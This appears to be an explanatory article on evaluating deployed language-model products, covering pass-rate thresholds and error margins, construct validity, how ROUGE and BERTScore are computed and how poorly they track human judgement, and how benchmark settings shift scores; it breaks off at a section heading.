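# Evaluating deployed language-model systems: what benchmarks, text-overlap metrics and application-specific tests can show

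## Deployed systems and the claims an evaluation can support

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a vast amount of text, that produces text in reply to text. Companies build these models into products such as customer-service chat, document search, summarising tools and coding assistants. Evaluation means finding out how well these products perform. A product team can look up the model's score on a public benchmark, which is a published set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. It can compare the product's text with a reference text, usually an answer that a person wrote beforehand, using a similarity formula such as ROUGE or BERTScore. Or it can write an application-specific evaluation, with test cases and checks based on the product's own tasks and rules. Each method yields a number, and how useful that number is depends on what someone wants to conclude from it.

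### The model and the system around it

Users interact with a language model only as part of a deployed system, which is the whole product, including the model and its instructions, documents, tools, interface and safeguards. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI), calls the model the "core engine" of this larger product.

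An online retailer of household electronics might run a support assistant in a chat window. A customer writes that her headphones arrived broken and asks for a refund. An input filter removes the card number she pasted in before anything reaches the model. A retrieval component searches the retailer's help pages for passages on refunds, and a lookup tool fetches her order record. The software adds these to the system prompt, which contains standing instructions on tone and on what the assistant may promise, and sends everything to the model. The model writes a reply, an output filter checks it, and the chat window displays it beside a button for reaching a human agent. Most of these parts also appear in the typical application described in the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development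 Authority (IMDA).

Any part of the system can cause a wrong answer. If retrieval returns last year's refund page, even an excellent model will write a fluent but wrong reply. An application can also give the right answer after retrieving irrelevant documents, as IMDA points out, so a correct reply does not prove that every part worked. The same weakness also causes different harm in different products. Singapore AISI gives the example of fabrication, which may produce a false historical fact in a general-purpose model and an invented refund policy in a customer-service chatbot. A system that can take actions might pay out the wrong refund, or tell the customer that it has done something it has not.

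A score for the model therefore measures only one component of the deployed system. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, call this model-level evaluation and distinguish it from product-level evaluation, which covers the model, the interface and how people work with them. A strong model presumably makes a good assistant more likely, but how much more likely has to be measured.

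### Three claims that need different evidence

Suppose the retailer's team runs 200 customer questions through the assistant and finds 180 of the replies correct, a pass rate of 90%. Three people in the company want to use that figure. A manager wants to show that the system is good enough to release (the release claim). A buyer choosing between two vendors wants to show that system A is better than system B (the comparison claim). An engineer who rewrote the system prompt last week wants to show that the change improved the system (the change claim).

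The 90% score can help the manager if the team has already decided what score it would accept. IMDA recommends setting the threshold before the test, so that the team doesn't adjust it to fit the result, and documenting the evidence for any later change. A regulation may set the threshold. Otherwise the team can base it on the performance of the human staff whose work the system replaces, of similar products or of the previous version. Some failures deserve a threshold of zero, which IMDA calls a hard gate. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has a default threshold of 95% safe responses, but a single failure on something like advice that could mislead citizens calls for investigation whatever the overall score. If the retailer sets a hard gate for invented refund policies, a single one among the 20 wrong replies blocks the release, even if 90% meets the overall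 threshold.

The figure is useless to the buyer without the other vendor's result on the same questions under the same grading. If that result is 80%, he has good evidence that the first assistant handles these questions better, but still no evidence that either is fit for release. If the retailer's human agents get 97% right, both assistants are bad options.

The engineer's claim that her new prompt improved the assistant is the hardest to support. Even if the score rose from 84% to 90% after her rewrite, somebody may have corrected the help pages that same week, or the vendor may have updated the model. She has to run the system with the old prompt and with the new one while holding everything else fixed, a version of the with-and-without test that IMDA describes for components. Teams often cannot trace results to a cause in this way. The practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues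 interviewed had evaluation data but could not tell whether failures came from the prompt, the retrieval or the model. The overall pass rate can also hide new failures, since it may still rise when a prompt fixes ten refund answers but breaks four delivery answers.

### Quality, measurement, metric and criterion

All three people lean on the word "correct", and somebody had to decide what it means. Van der Maden and colleagues separate the decisions involved. First comes the quality that the team cares about, which researchers call a construct. A measurement turns that quality into observations, a metric turns observations into a number, and a criterion says what result is acceptable. For the support assistant, two different qualities might work out like this:

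| | Policy accuracy | Problem resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Replies agree with the retailer's policy and the order record | Customers get their problem solved |
| Measurement | A support lead checks each reply against the policy page and the order | The retailer looks for a second contact about the same order within seven days |
| Metric | Share of replies that she marks correct | Share of conversations with no second contact |
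| Criterion | At least 85% correct, and no invented policy | At least the share that human agents achieve |

A criterion can apply at two levels. One rule settles whether a single reply passes, and the pass rate is the share of test cases that meet it. Another settles whether the pass rate is high enough. (The word has a second use in the research literature: Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, use "criterion" for anything directly measurable, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular textbook.)

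Checking policy accuracy on 200 stored questions is an offline evaluation, which scores outputs on stored or simulated inputs without affecting users. Problem resolution is an online outcome, which the team measures on real users of the live system. An A/B test randomly assigns users to two versions of a system and compares their outcomes.

### Construct validity and correlation

The metric in the resolution column is exact and easy to compute, but it partly measures something other than the quality in the top row, because a customer who gives up in disgust and never writes again counts as a success.

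Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality people take it to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where nobody can observe a trait such as personality directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies it to language models and defines it by the evidence a score gives for claims about the quality of interest. NIST, the US standards agency, lists it as an open question in AI measurement because claims about a capability often do not match what the benchmark measured.

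Validity is a property of claims as well as tests. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of a system that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems accurately. Its accuracy is reasonable evidence that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but weak evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert, because the second claim goes much further beyond what was measured. The score can still support the narrower claim even if it doesn't support the one about reasoning. Similarly, the support assistant's 90% is decent evidence that it answers policy questions of this kind correctly, weaker evidence that it solves customers' problems, and almost no evidence about whether they trust it.

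To check whether its test measures what it is meant to, the retailer could use a set of checks that Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) borrow from the social sciences in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*. Content validity is whether the 200 questions cover the things customers ask about. Convergent validity is whether the scores agree with another measure of the same quality that has already proved sound, such as a careful audit by senior staff. Discriminant validity is whether the scores differ from measures of other qualities. If the support lead's marks follow the politeness of the replies, for example, she may be grading politeness instead of the intended quality. Predictive validity is whether the scores predict something outside the test, such as repeat contacts. Wallach and colleagues argue that an instrument that is valid in one context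 must be examined again in the next, so the retailer would need to re-examine its test before using it for a new pharmacy business.

Agreement between two measures usually comes down to a correlation. For paired values $x_i$ and $y_i$, with means $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, the Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

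Pearson's correlation runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relation. Rank correlations use only the order of the items. Kendall's rank correlation is the share of item pairs that the two measures order the same way minus the share they order differently, so it also runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose four versions of the assistant have offline pass rates of 80, 84, 88 and 92% and resolve 61, 60, 66 and 69% of real conversations, respectively. The Pearson correlation between the two measures is 0.91, but Kendall's is 0.67 because the measures rank one of the six pairs of versions in opposite orders. The correlation therefore depends on which coefficient is computed. It also depends on whether the items compared are whole systems or individual replies, since a measure can rank systems well and replies badly. Four versions are also far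 too few to support a firm conclusion. Every resolution rate in the example is at least 19 points below the matching pass rate, and neither coefficient reflects that gap. High correlation across systems is therefore evidence that an offline test picks the better system, but it doesn't show that the system is good enough to release.

### The margin of error of a pass rate

Even a perfectly valid test has a limited number of cases. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. A different draw would have given a somewhat different pass rate, and the standard error estimates the typical size of that difference. For a pass rate $p$ on $n$ independent cases,

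$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times as large. With 90% on 200 cases, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/200} = 0.0212$, or 2.1 percentage points, and the margin is about 4.2 points. The interval runs from 85.8 to 94.2%. That clears a release threshold of 85%, narrowly, and would not clear one of 88%. Because $n$ sits under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many cases. With only 50 cases it would be 8.3 points.

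Part of this uncertainty comes from the system itself. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a model can answer a question correctly in one run and incorrectly in the next. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a statistics library for evaluations, notes that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. The formula already includes this randomness when each question gets one reply. Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces it, but doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from which questions are in the test. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16% of them.

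The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, and they often are not. If the retailer's team wrote 20 questions and rephrased each one ten ways, it has 200 cases. If all ten phrasings of a question always pass or fail together, those 200 cases are only as informative as 20 independent ones, and the margin is 13 points. Real tests fall between this extreme and full independence. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping of questions by passage made the standard error about three times as large.

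For the comparison claim, the buyer needs a margin of error on the gap between the two systems. Suppose assistant A passes 180 of the 200 cases and assistant B passes 172, a gap of 4 points. If the buyer treats these as two separate samples, the margin is 6.4 points and A's lead may be luck. But both assistants answered the same questions, and most questions are easy for both or hard for both. Miller recommends taking the difference case by case, which removes that shared variation. If A alone passed 10 cases and B alone passed 2, the margin shrinks to 3.4 points, which is smaller than A's lead. If A alone passed 16 and B alone passed 8, the margin is 4.8 points, which is larger than the lead. The buyer needs the individual results to tell these situations apart, because the pass rates are the same in both.

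### What the margin leaves out

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) separates accuracy on the fixed questions in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. Miller's margin concerns the second, so it applies to customers' questions only if they are similar to the test questions. Whether they are is a question of external validity, which is the extent to which results under test conditions carry over to real ones. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses the example of a customer-facing application to explain that prompt format, interaction style and task difficulty should come close to real use.

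Suppose 160 of the retailer's 200 test cases ask where an order is, and the assistant passes 95% of them. The other 40 are refund disputes, and it passes 70% of those. That makes 152 plus 28, or 180 correct, which gives the 90% pass rate. After the holidays, half of the real questions are refund disputes. The assistant has not changed, but its pass rate on real questions is now 82.5%, below the release threshold and outside the interval of 85.8% to 94.2%. A test of 20,000 cases in the old proportions would have reduced the margin of error to 0.4 points, but the estimate would still have been centred on 90%.

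Once the retailer knows the real proportions, it can correct for a shift like this by weighting the results for each kind of question to match. Weighting cannot help with kinds of questions that the test leaves out. Customers write about three orders in one message, change their story halfway through, or ask in a language the team did not think to include, and the retailer cannot tell from the 200 results how well the assistant handles these messages.

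## ROUGE and BERTScore: how they are computed and how well they match human judgement

To check policy accuracy on the retailer's 200 test cases, a support lead had to read every reply. Once the team has written a reference text for each question, a text-overlap metric can instead score each reply automatically by comparing it with the reference. In *ROUGE*, the 2004 paper that introduced the best-known of these metrics, Lin estimated that even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a series of tests for summarising programs, would take over 3,000 hours of work.

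ROUGE matches words in the output against words in a reference text. BERTScore, introduced in 2019, does this with learned word vectors. BLEU, an older metric from machine translation, resembles ROUGE but measures the share of the output's word sequences that occur in the reference, with a penalty for very short outputs. All three are based on the assumption that a text closer to the reference is better, but whether that holds depends heavily on the task.

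### Counting shared words

ROUGE-N counts the n-grams, or runs of $n$ consecutive words, that an output shares with its reference. Precision is the share of the output's n-grams that match, recall is the share of the reference's n-grams that match, and F1 combines the two:

$$P = \frac{\text{matching n-grams}}{\text{n-grams in output}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{matching n-grams}}{\text{n-grams in reference}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

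Lin defined ROUGE-N by recall alone. That suited DUC, where all systems wrote summaries of about the same length. When lengths vary, padding a summary can raise its recall but never lower it. Later studies therefore often report F1, as *FREDSum* (Rennard, Shang and colleagues, 2023) does for summaries of French political debates.

ROUGE-L has no fixed $n$. It finds the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between:

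$$P_L = \frac{\text{LCS length}}{\text{words in output}}, \qquad R_L = \frac{\text{LCS length}}{\text{words in reference}}$$

F1 is calculated as before. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman", and the two candidates are "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". ROUGE-2 gives both the same score because each shares only the pair "the gunman" with the reference. ROUGE-L distinguishes them, giving 0.75 to the first and 0.5 to the second, which reverses who kills whom.

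Now suppose a customer asks the retailer's assistant when her order will come. The reference is "Your parcel will arrive on Tuesday", and Tuesday is the true date. Three possible replies score as follows:

| Reply | ROUGE-1 precision | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Your parcel will not arrive on Tuesday" (false) | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
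| "Your parcel will arrive on Thursday" (false) | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| "Expect delivery Tuesday" (correct) | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |

The reply with "not" contains all six words of the reference and one more, so its ROUGE-1 precision is 6/7 and its recall is 6/6. Four of its six 2-grams match the reference's five, so its ROUGE-2 precision is 4/6, its recall is 4/5 and its F1 is 0.73. The correct reply shares only the word "Tuesday" with the reference, and no 2-grams. Lin's recall-only definition would widen the ROUGE-1 gap, with 1.0 for the reply that denies the delivery and 0.17 for the reply that confirms it.

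ROUGE weights every word equally, so one word that reverses the meaning of a seven-word reply lowers the reply's precision by one seventh.

### Matching word vectors

BERTScore, introduced by Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. The program splits both texts into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then runs each text through a language model such as BERT, which turns every token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector depends on the surrounding words, so "charge" has different vectors in "delivery charge" and "charge your headphones".

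Let the reference have $k$ tokens with vectors $\mathbf{r}_1,\dots,\mathbf{r}_k$, and the output $l$ tokens with vectors $\mathbf{o}_1,\dots,\mathbf{o}_l$. For every pair of a reference token and an output token, the program computes the cosine similarity $c_{ij}$, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{r}_i \cdot \mathbf{o}_j}{\lVert \mathbf{r}_i \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{o}_j \rVert}$$

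It then pairs each token with its most similar token in the other text. This is greedy matching: several tokens may choose the same partner. Averaging the best similarities over the reference's tokens gives recall, and averaging over the output's tokens gives precision:

$$R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \max_{j} c_{ij}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{j=1}^{l} \max_{i} c_{ij}$$

F1 combines them as in ROUGE. The following similarities for the correct parcel reply are invented, to show the arithmetic:

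| | your | parcel | will | arrive | on | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| expect | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| delivery | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Tuesday | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Recall is the average of the highest value in each column, 0.73. Precision is the average of the highest value in each row, 0.80, and F1 is 0.77. In the reply with "not", every reference word has an exact match. If those six matches score 0.95 (slightly below 1, because the extra word changes the context) and the best match for "not" scores 0.7, F1 is 0.93. On these numbers, BERTScore greatly narrows the gap between the two replies but still ranks them in the wrong order.

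Two refinements are optional. Inverse document frequency (idf) weighting makes rare words count for more. The weight of a token $w$ is

$$\text{idf}(w) = -\log\left(\text{share of reference sentences that contain } w\right)$$

If "Tuesday" occurs in 2% of the retailer's references and "not" occurs in 20%, their weights are 3.9 and 1.6. Weighting would therefore make the date matter more and the negation less in the parcel example. Zhang and colleagues found that weighting helped noticeably with image captions but only occasionally with translations.

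Baseline rescaling deals with the fact that raw scores crowd together near the top of the scale. Zhang and colleagues paired random sentences a million times for each language and model, took the average score $b$ of these unrelated pairs, and replaced each score $s$ with

$$\hat{s} = \frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

Rescaling with a baseline of 0.6 would change the two parcel replies' scores from 0.93 and 0.77 to 0.83 and 0.41. This only makes the scores easier to read and doesn't affect their order.

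### Paraphrase, negation, names and numbers

BERTScore fixes the most obvious fault of word matching. Zhang and colleagues give the example of the reference "people like foreign cars", for which BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore compares word vectors, and those for "foreign" and "imported" are close, so a good paraphrase no longer scores like an unrelated sentence.

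ROUGE and BERTScore both have more trouble telling true paraphrases from false ones when the false ones use the same words in a different order. Zhang and colleagues tested the metrics on sentence pairs from PAWS, a dataset in which small rearrangements change the meaning, as when "Flights from New York to Florida" becomes "Flights from Florida to New York". ROUGE-1 gives that pair a perfect score. The researchers measured how often a true paraphrase scores higher than a false one, where guessing would give 0.5. On ordinary question pairs, ROUGE-L reached 0.74 and BERTScore 0.76. On the rearranged pairs, ROUGE-L fell to 0.54 and BERTScore to 0.69. BERTScore did clearly better on these pairs, but it still scored the false paraphrase higher about three times in ten.

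There is less evidence on negation. In *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, a review of evaluation metrics, Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) warn that vector-based metrics may score sentences with opposite meanings as similar, but they give no error rate. Shen and Wan (2023) give one example for ROUGE in *OpinSummEval*. A reference summary of restaurant reviews included advice to avoid the gyros. A model's summary described the gyro meat as fresh and included a promise to come back, yet it scored 34 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, above that model's average of 27.

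A summary can use the right names and still get the facts wrong. In *Neural Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019) quote an article about a teacher who tackled a student gunman, and a machine summary in which the teacher opened fire. They checked 200 machine summaries of news articles by hand and found factual inconsistencies in 60. ROUGE has no step that would catch these errors because it doesn't use the article.

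A wrong date or amount is usually a single token, and weekdays occur in such similar contexts that a wrong "Thursday" probably lowers a reply's BERTScore very little. In *JUDGEBERT*, Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025) tested BERTScore on text where such details decide the rating. Five law students compared 297 passages from French-language insurance forms with machine-simplified versions and rated from one to ten how well the legal meaning survived, taking off points for errors such as a missing coverage limit. BERTScore correlated with their ratings at 0.46 and was higher than the human rating in 82% of test cases, which is the dangerous direction of error for an insurer. However, the result is less reliable because the researchers ran an English version of BERTScore on French text and the students agreed poorly with each other.

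### Agreement on systems and on single outputs

A metric can agree with people in two different ways, and Shen and Wan give a formula for each. Let $m_{ij}$ be the metric's score for system $j$ on item $i$ and $h_{ij}$ the human rating of the same output, with $N$ items and $K$ systems, and let $C$ be a correlation coefficient. System-level agreement averages first and correlates afterwards:

$$r_{\text{system}} = C\big((\bar{m}_1,\dots,\bar{m}_K),\,(\bar{h}_1,\dots,\bar{h}_K)\big)$$

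Output-level agreement correlates within each item and averages afterwards:

$$r_{\text{output}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C\big((m_{i1},\dots,m_{iK}),\,(h_{i1},\dots,h_{iK})\big)$$

Averaging scores over many items cancels much of the error. If ROUGE scores good paraphrases too low at random, it will do so about equally for every system, and the ranking of systems may still be correct. The score of any single reply remains unreliable. A buyer choosing between two vendors needs a metric that agrees with human judgement at the system level, while an engineer looking for the bad replies in a batch needs one that agrees on individual outputs.

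Lin's original study tested ROUGE only at system level, correlating each system's average ROUGE score with its average human rating in the DUC 2001 to 2003 data. For 100-word summaries of single documents, with one reference each, the Pearson correlations for ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L were 0.98 to 0.99 across the 14 systems of 2002 and 0.76 to 0.84 across the 12 systems of 2001. Correlations were lower for summaries of several documents. In the 2001 data, ROUGE-1's correlation was 0.48, below the 0.53 needed for statistical significance at the 95% level with 14 systems.

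The human ratings in that study also measured something close to what ROUGE measures. Judges estimated how much of the content of one human-written summary the system's summary covered. Lin showed that counting shared words can approximate a person's estimate of shared content. The study did not test whether the summaries were accurate or useful to a reader.

Zhang and colleagues reported how well BERTScore agrees with human ratings of whole systems and of single sentences, using data from a 2018 machine translation competition with 149 systems. For translation into English from seven languages, its system-level Pearson correlation was at least 0.988 for every language except Turkish, which had only five systems and a correlation of 0.499. For single sentences, BERTScore's Kendall rank correlation ranged from 0.264 to 0.550, compared with 0.145 to 0.415 for BLEU. A Kendall value of 0.55 means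 that the metric puts roughly 78 in 100 pairs of translations in the same order as people do, and 0.264 means roughly 63 in 100.

The same paper shows that a metric can correlate very highly with human scores and still rarely pick the best system. Zhang and colleagues created 10,000 artificial systems by mixing sentences from real ones, drew 100 at a time, and recorded how often a metric's top choice was also the one people rated highest. BERTScore succeeded 82% of the time for German into English but only 17.5% for Czech into English, although its correlation with human scores across the artificial Czech-to-English systems was 0.978. BLEU did worse on Czech, at 13.4%. Buyers usually choose between good systems, and a metric that separates good systems from bad ones can still fail to pick the best of the good ones.

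Kryściński and colleagues found this problem in news summaries. They collected outputs from 13 systems on 100 articles, and five people rated each summary for relevance, factual consistency, fluency and coherence. With one reference per article, the Pearson correlations between ROUGE and the ratings were between 0.03 and 0.08, and the Kendall correlations were between 0.27 and 0.31. Lin's systems had presumably differed a lot in quality, but these 13 all had ROUGE-1 scores between 39.5 and 41.6 out of 100, and differences that small are mostly noise. Five of the 13 scored below a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article. Oliva and colleagues cite several other studies in which metrics were good at identifying weak systems but became unreliable among strong ones.

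Goyal, Li and Durrett found in 2022 (as Oliva and colleagues report) that people preferred GPT-3's news summaries to those of older systems, while reference-based metrics ranked the older systems' summaries higher. A likely reason is that the older systems had learned to imitate the style of the reference summaries and GPT-3 had not.

### Comparisons since GPT-3

Results from newer studies vary so much that no single coefficient can summarize how well these metrics match human judgement. Rennard and colleagues had people rate summaries of 50 of the French debates, some written by humans and others by three models. ROUGE-L and BERTScore both correlated with informativeness at 0.69 and with faithfulness to the debate at 0.64. Shen and Wan had two annotators rate 14 systems on 100 test cases of restaurant and shop reviews. ROUGE-1's system-level Kendall correlations were negative on all four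 qualities, from −0.02 for readability to −0.29 for getting the sentiment right. The recall version of BERTScore did better, at 0.13 to 0.44, but only its correlation with readability was statistically significant.

*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, reports one of the better results for these metrics. ROUGE correlated at 0.68 with reviewers' blind grades for 45 written solutions, 30 by people and 15 by language models. BERTScore correlated at 0.59 with the grades for the 15 model-written solutions. By the standard approximation, the 95% intervals are about 0.48 to 0.81 for ROUGE and 0.11 to 0.85 for BERTScore, so the BERTScore estimate is too imprecise to show much. Word matching may work here because legal solutions follow a set scheme and use set terms. ROUGE's correlation with a language-model judge's grades varied across the benchmark, though, at 0.69, 0.52 and 0.25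 on three collections of tasks.

By contrast, ROUGE and BLEU correlated very poorly with human ratings in *BALSAM* (2025), an Arabic benchmark for which people rated every tested model's answers to 20 questions per category. BERTScore did better, but its correlation varied widely between categories and was low on average. A language-model judge, the usual replacement for these metrics, agreed closely with people across categories. All three metrics generally matched the ratings better when another model first extracted the short answer from each output. Evidently, they had matched poorly partly because chat models surround an answer with text that a short reference does not contain.

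The metrics thus work best where the task dictates the wording. In their review, Oliva and colleagues similarly conclude that word matching suits short factual text, vector matching handles paraphrase better, and neither correlates consistently with human judgement across tasks.

### The choice of reference

A reference text is one person's answer, and someone else would have written a different one. Suppose the retailer adds a second reference, "Expect delivery on Tuesday", and follows Lin's rule of keeping the best score over all references. The ROUGE-1 F1 score of the correct reply "Expect delivery Tuesday" then rises from 0.22 to 0.86, although the reply is the same. The false reply with "not" still scores 0.92.

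Longer texts leave more choice about what to include in a summary. Kryściński and colleagues asked five people to mark the important sentences in news articles that averaged 17 sentences. At least three of the five agreed on an average of 0.6 sentences per article. This rose to 1.4 when the researchers supplied three questions that the summary had to answer. People disagree less when the task is narrower, so the reference summaries are less arbitrary.

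References can also be faulty. Kryściński and colleagues found that about 4% of examples in the test portion of CNN/DailyMail, the news collection on which many summarising systems competed, had flaws such as links to other articles or stray web code in the reference summaries. Better references can help, as in a study described by Oliva and colleagues where new summaries by freelance writers improved ROUGE-L's agreement with human ratings of faithfulness. Using multiple references raised the correlations with human judgement slightly in much of Lin's data but lowered them in the study by Kryściński and colleagues.

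### Same name, different number

ROUGE and BERTScore can each be calculated in several ways. Lin tested 17 ROUGE variants, with and without stemming (reducing words to their stems) and with and without stopwords such as "the" and "of". On the 2001 multi-document summaries, removing stopwords raised ROUGE-1's correlation with human judgements from 0.48 to 0.86. Later studies disagree on which variant is best. Oliva and colleagues cite one that found ROUGE-1 the weakest for news and ROUGE-4 the strongest, and another that found ROUGE-1 the best.

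ROUGE scores also depend on the tokenizer, the software component that splits text into words. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) reports that the default ROUGE tokenizer discards Cyrillic letters. This leaves ROUGE almost nothing to count in Ukrainian text. A retailer's assistant could answer customers perfectly in Ukrainian and still score very low, and the retailer couldn't tell why from the score alone.

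BERTScore depends on which language model supplies the vectors, which of the model's layers the program reads, and whether it applies weighting and rescaling. Its correlation with human judgement can also differ widely between precision, recall and F1. For image captions by 12 systems, Zhang and colleagues found correlations of −0.105 for precision, 0.322 for F1 and 0.888 for recall. Two BERTScore figures are therefore comparable only if the same version of the software produced both with the same settings.

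### Why a pass mark has no meaning

The manager who wants to release the assistant needs a pass mark, and a text-overlap metric does not provide one. In the parcel example, no ROUGE-1 pass mark accepts the correct reply and rejects the one that denies the delivery. Any mark between 0.23 and 0.92 passes the denial and fails the correct reply, while a lower mark passes both and a higher one fails both.

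BERTScore is also hard to interpret because its scores tend to fall in a narrow, high range. In *What Comes Next?* (2026), a benchmark of story continuation, BERTScore ranged from 8.02 to 9.08 on a ten-point scale across 32 configurations, while the average of three language-model judges ranged from 3.30 to 9.39. Beauchemin and colleagues found that BERTScore never came near zero, even for unrelated legal sentences. A score of 0.80 therefore doesn't mean that the output is 80% right, and it may be among the lowest of the systems compared.

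On the French debates, a small difference in BERTScore accompanied a large difference in faithfulness. BARThez, an older summarising model, scored 69.7 out of 100, and ChatGPT scored 75.3. People found invented content in 48 of BARThez's 50 summaries and in 19 of ChatGPT's, and rated faithfulness at 1.8 out of 5 for BARThez and 4.5 for ChatGPT. BERTScore ranked the two models in the same order as people did, but nobody could have told from BARThez's score that nearly all its summaries contained invented content.

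Lin's software offers a partial solution because it can score human-written references against each other to estimate what a person would get. A team could use that estimate as its standard. The output of a system that meets it overlaps with the references as much as human writing does, but could still contain a misplaced "not" in every tenth reply.

### Should product teams use them?

Some practitioners would drop these metrics from product work almost entirely. *Are similarity metrics (BERTScore, ROUGE, etc.) useful for evaluating LLM outputs?* (2025), a Q&A entry on the engineer Hamel Husain's site, hamel.dev, calls them "not useful" for judging outputs in most AI applications. Its example is an assistant for estate agents, which might suggest unavailable viewings or mix up one type of client with another. A few lines of code can check a suggested viewing against the calendar, and a language-model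 judge can check for the mix-up, but a similarity score would catch neither error. The entry blames vendors of evaluation tools for promoting off-the-shelf metrics that waste engineers' time. It accepts similarity measures in search and recommendation, for example to debug the retrieval step of a system that looks up documents, and to measure how varied a set of outputs is.

The evidence supports Husain's view for the retailer's support replies, because a good reply can be written in dozens of ways and the errors that matter most are single words. Checking the promised date against the order record would show whether the date in the parcel example is right, without any reference text.

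One advantage of the metrics is speed. Zhang and colleagues scored 2,998 translated sentences with BERTScore in 15.6 seconds on one graphics card, and BLEU took 5.4 seconds. If the software stays fixed, the same text also always gets the same score, whereas human graders may not score it consistently. A team can therefore run the metrics on every stored case after every small change.

They also suit outputs with few correct wordings. For example, the retailer might have the assistant translate its standard delivery notices, which must use approved terms, so a free paraphrase would be an error. Where only one wording is correct, a simpler metric than ROUGE is enough. Oliva and colleagues cite a study of machine-written attack code in which exact match and edit distance (the number of changes that turn one text into the other) agreed best with human ratings, while ROUGE-4 and BLEU-4 did not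 track whether the code was correct.

ROUGE and BERTScore can't show that a system is ready for release, because no score separates acceptable output from unacceptable output. They give limited support to a claim that one system is better than another. A buyer has some evidence if one vendor's system beats another's by a wide margin on the same references and scoring software, and people have confirmed on a sample of that task that the metric ranks systems as they do. A lead of a point or two between strong systems is almost no evidence. An engineer who gets a higher score with a new prompt learns that the replies have moved closer to the reference wording, which may or may not be an improvement.

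The metric is more useful to her for detecting changes in the assistant's replies. Each night the software sends the assistant the same 200 stored questions and scores the new replies using last week's as references. She can run the unchanged system twice to measure how much the replies vary by chance. If two such runs usually have an average ROUGE-L of 0.80 and one morning the average is 0.55, something has changed, perhaps because the vendor updated the model, and she can read the replies that changed most. Like ROUGE-L itself, this check can miss a small change in wording that reverses the meaning. If the update had only added a "not" to one delivery reply, the average would hardly have moved.

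## How a public benchmark score is produced and what distorts it

The retailer's team has to write a reference text for every question before it can use ROUGE or BERTScore. For a public benchmark, researchers have already written the questions and answers, and vendors publish their models' scores. But each score depends on settings chosen by whoever ran the test.

### One score from start to finish

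*Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (Manik and Wang, 2026) tested seven freely downloadable models on four benchmarks under the same conditions. Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning, one of them, scored 30.3% on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

To get that number, Manik and Wang selected 238 of the questions. They put each one into a zero-shot prompt, which contains no worked examples, and told the model to reply with only the answer. Their software added the markers that the model's chat format requires and limited each reply to 256 tokens. The model had one attempt per question, with random word choice turned off. A program then extracted a letter from each reply and compared it with the answer key. The letters matched for 72 of the 238 questions, which gives 0.303. Manik and Wang gave ARC-Challenge a weight of 0.2 in the total score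 used for the study's overall ranking.

Benchmarks that test software repair need a harness, a program that lets the model open files, run commands and edit code. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) note in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* that changing the harness can shift a score on the same benchmark by more than 5 points, and that repeating a run can shift it by 1 to 3.

The rule for counting attempts can matter far more. A model that solves each task 30% of the time scores 30% with one attempt, but 83% if one success in five attempts is enough. Averaging the five attempts keeps the expected score at 30%. Miller advises against reducing noise by making the model's output less random, as Manik and Wang did, because that changes the behaviour under test.

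### How the parser and the prompt change the order

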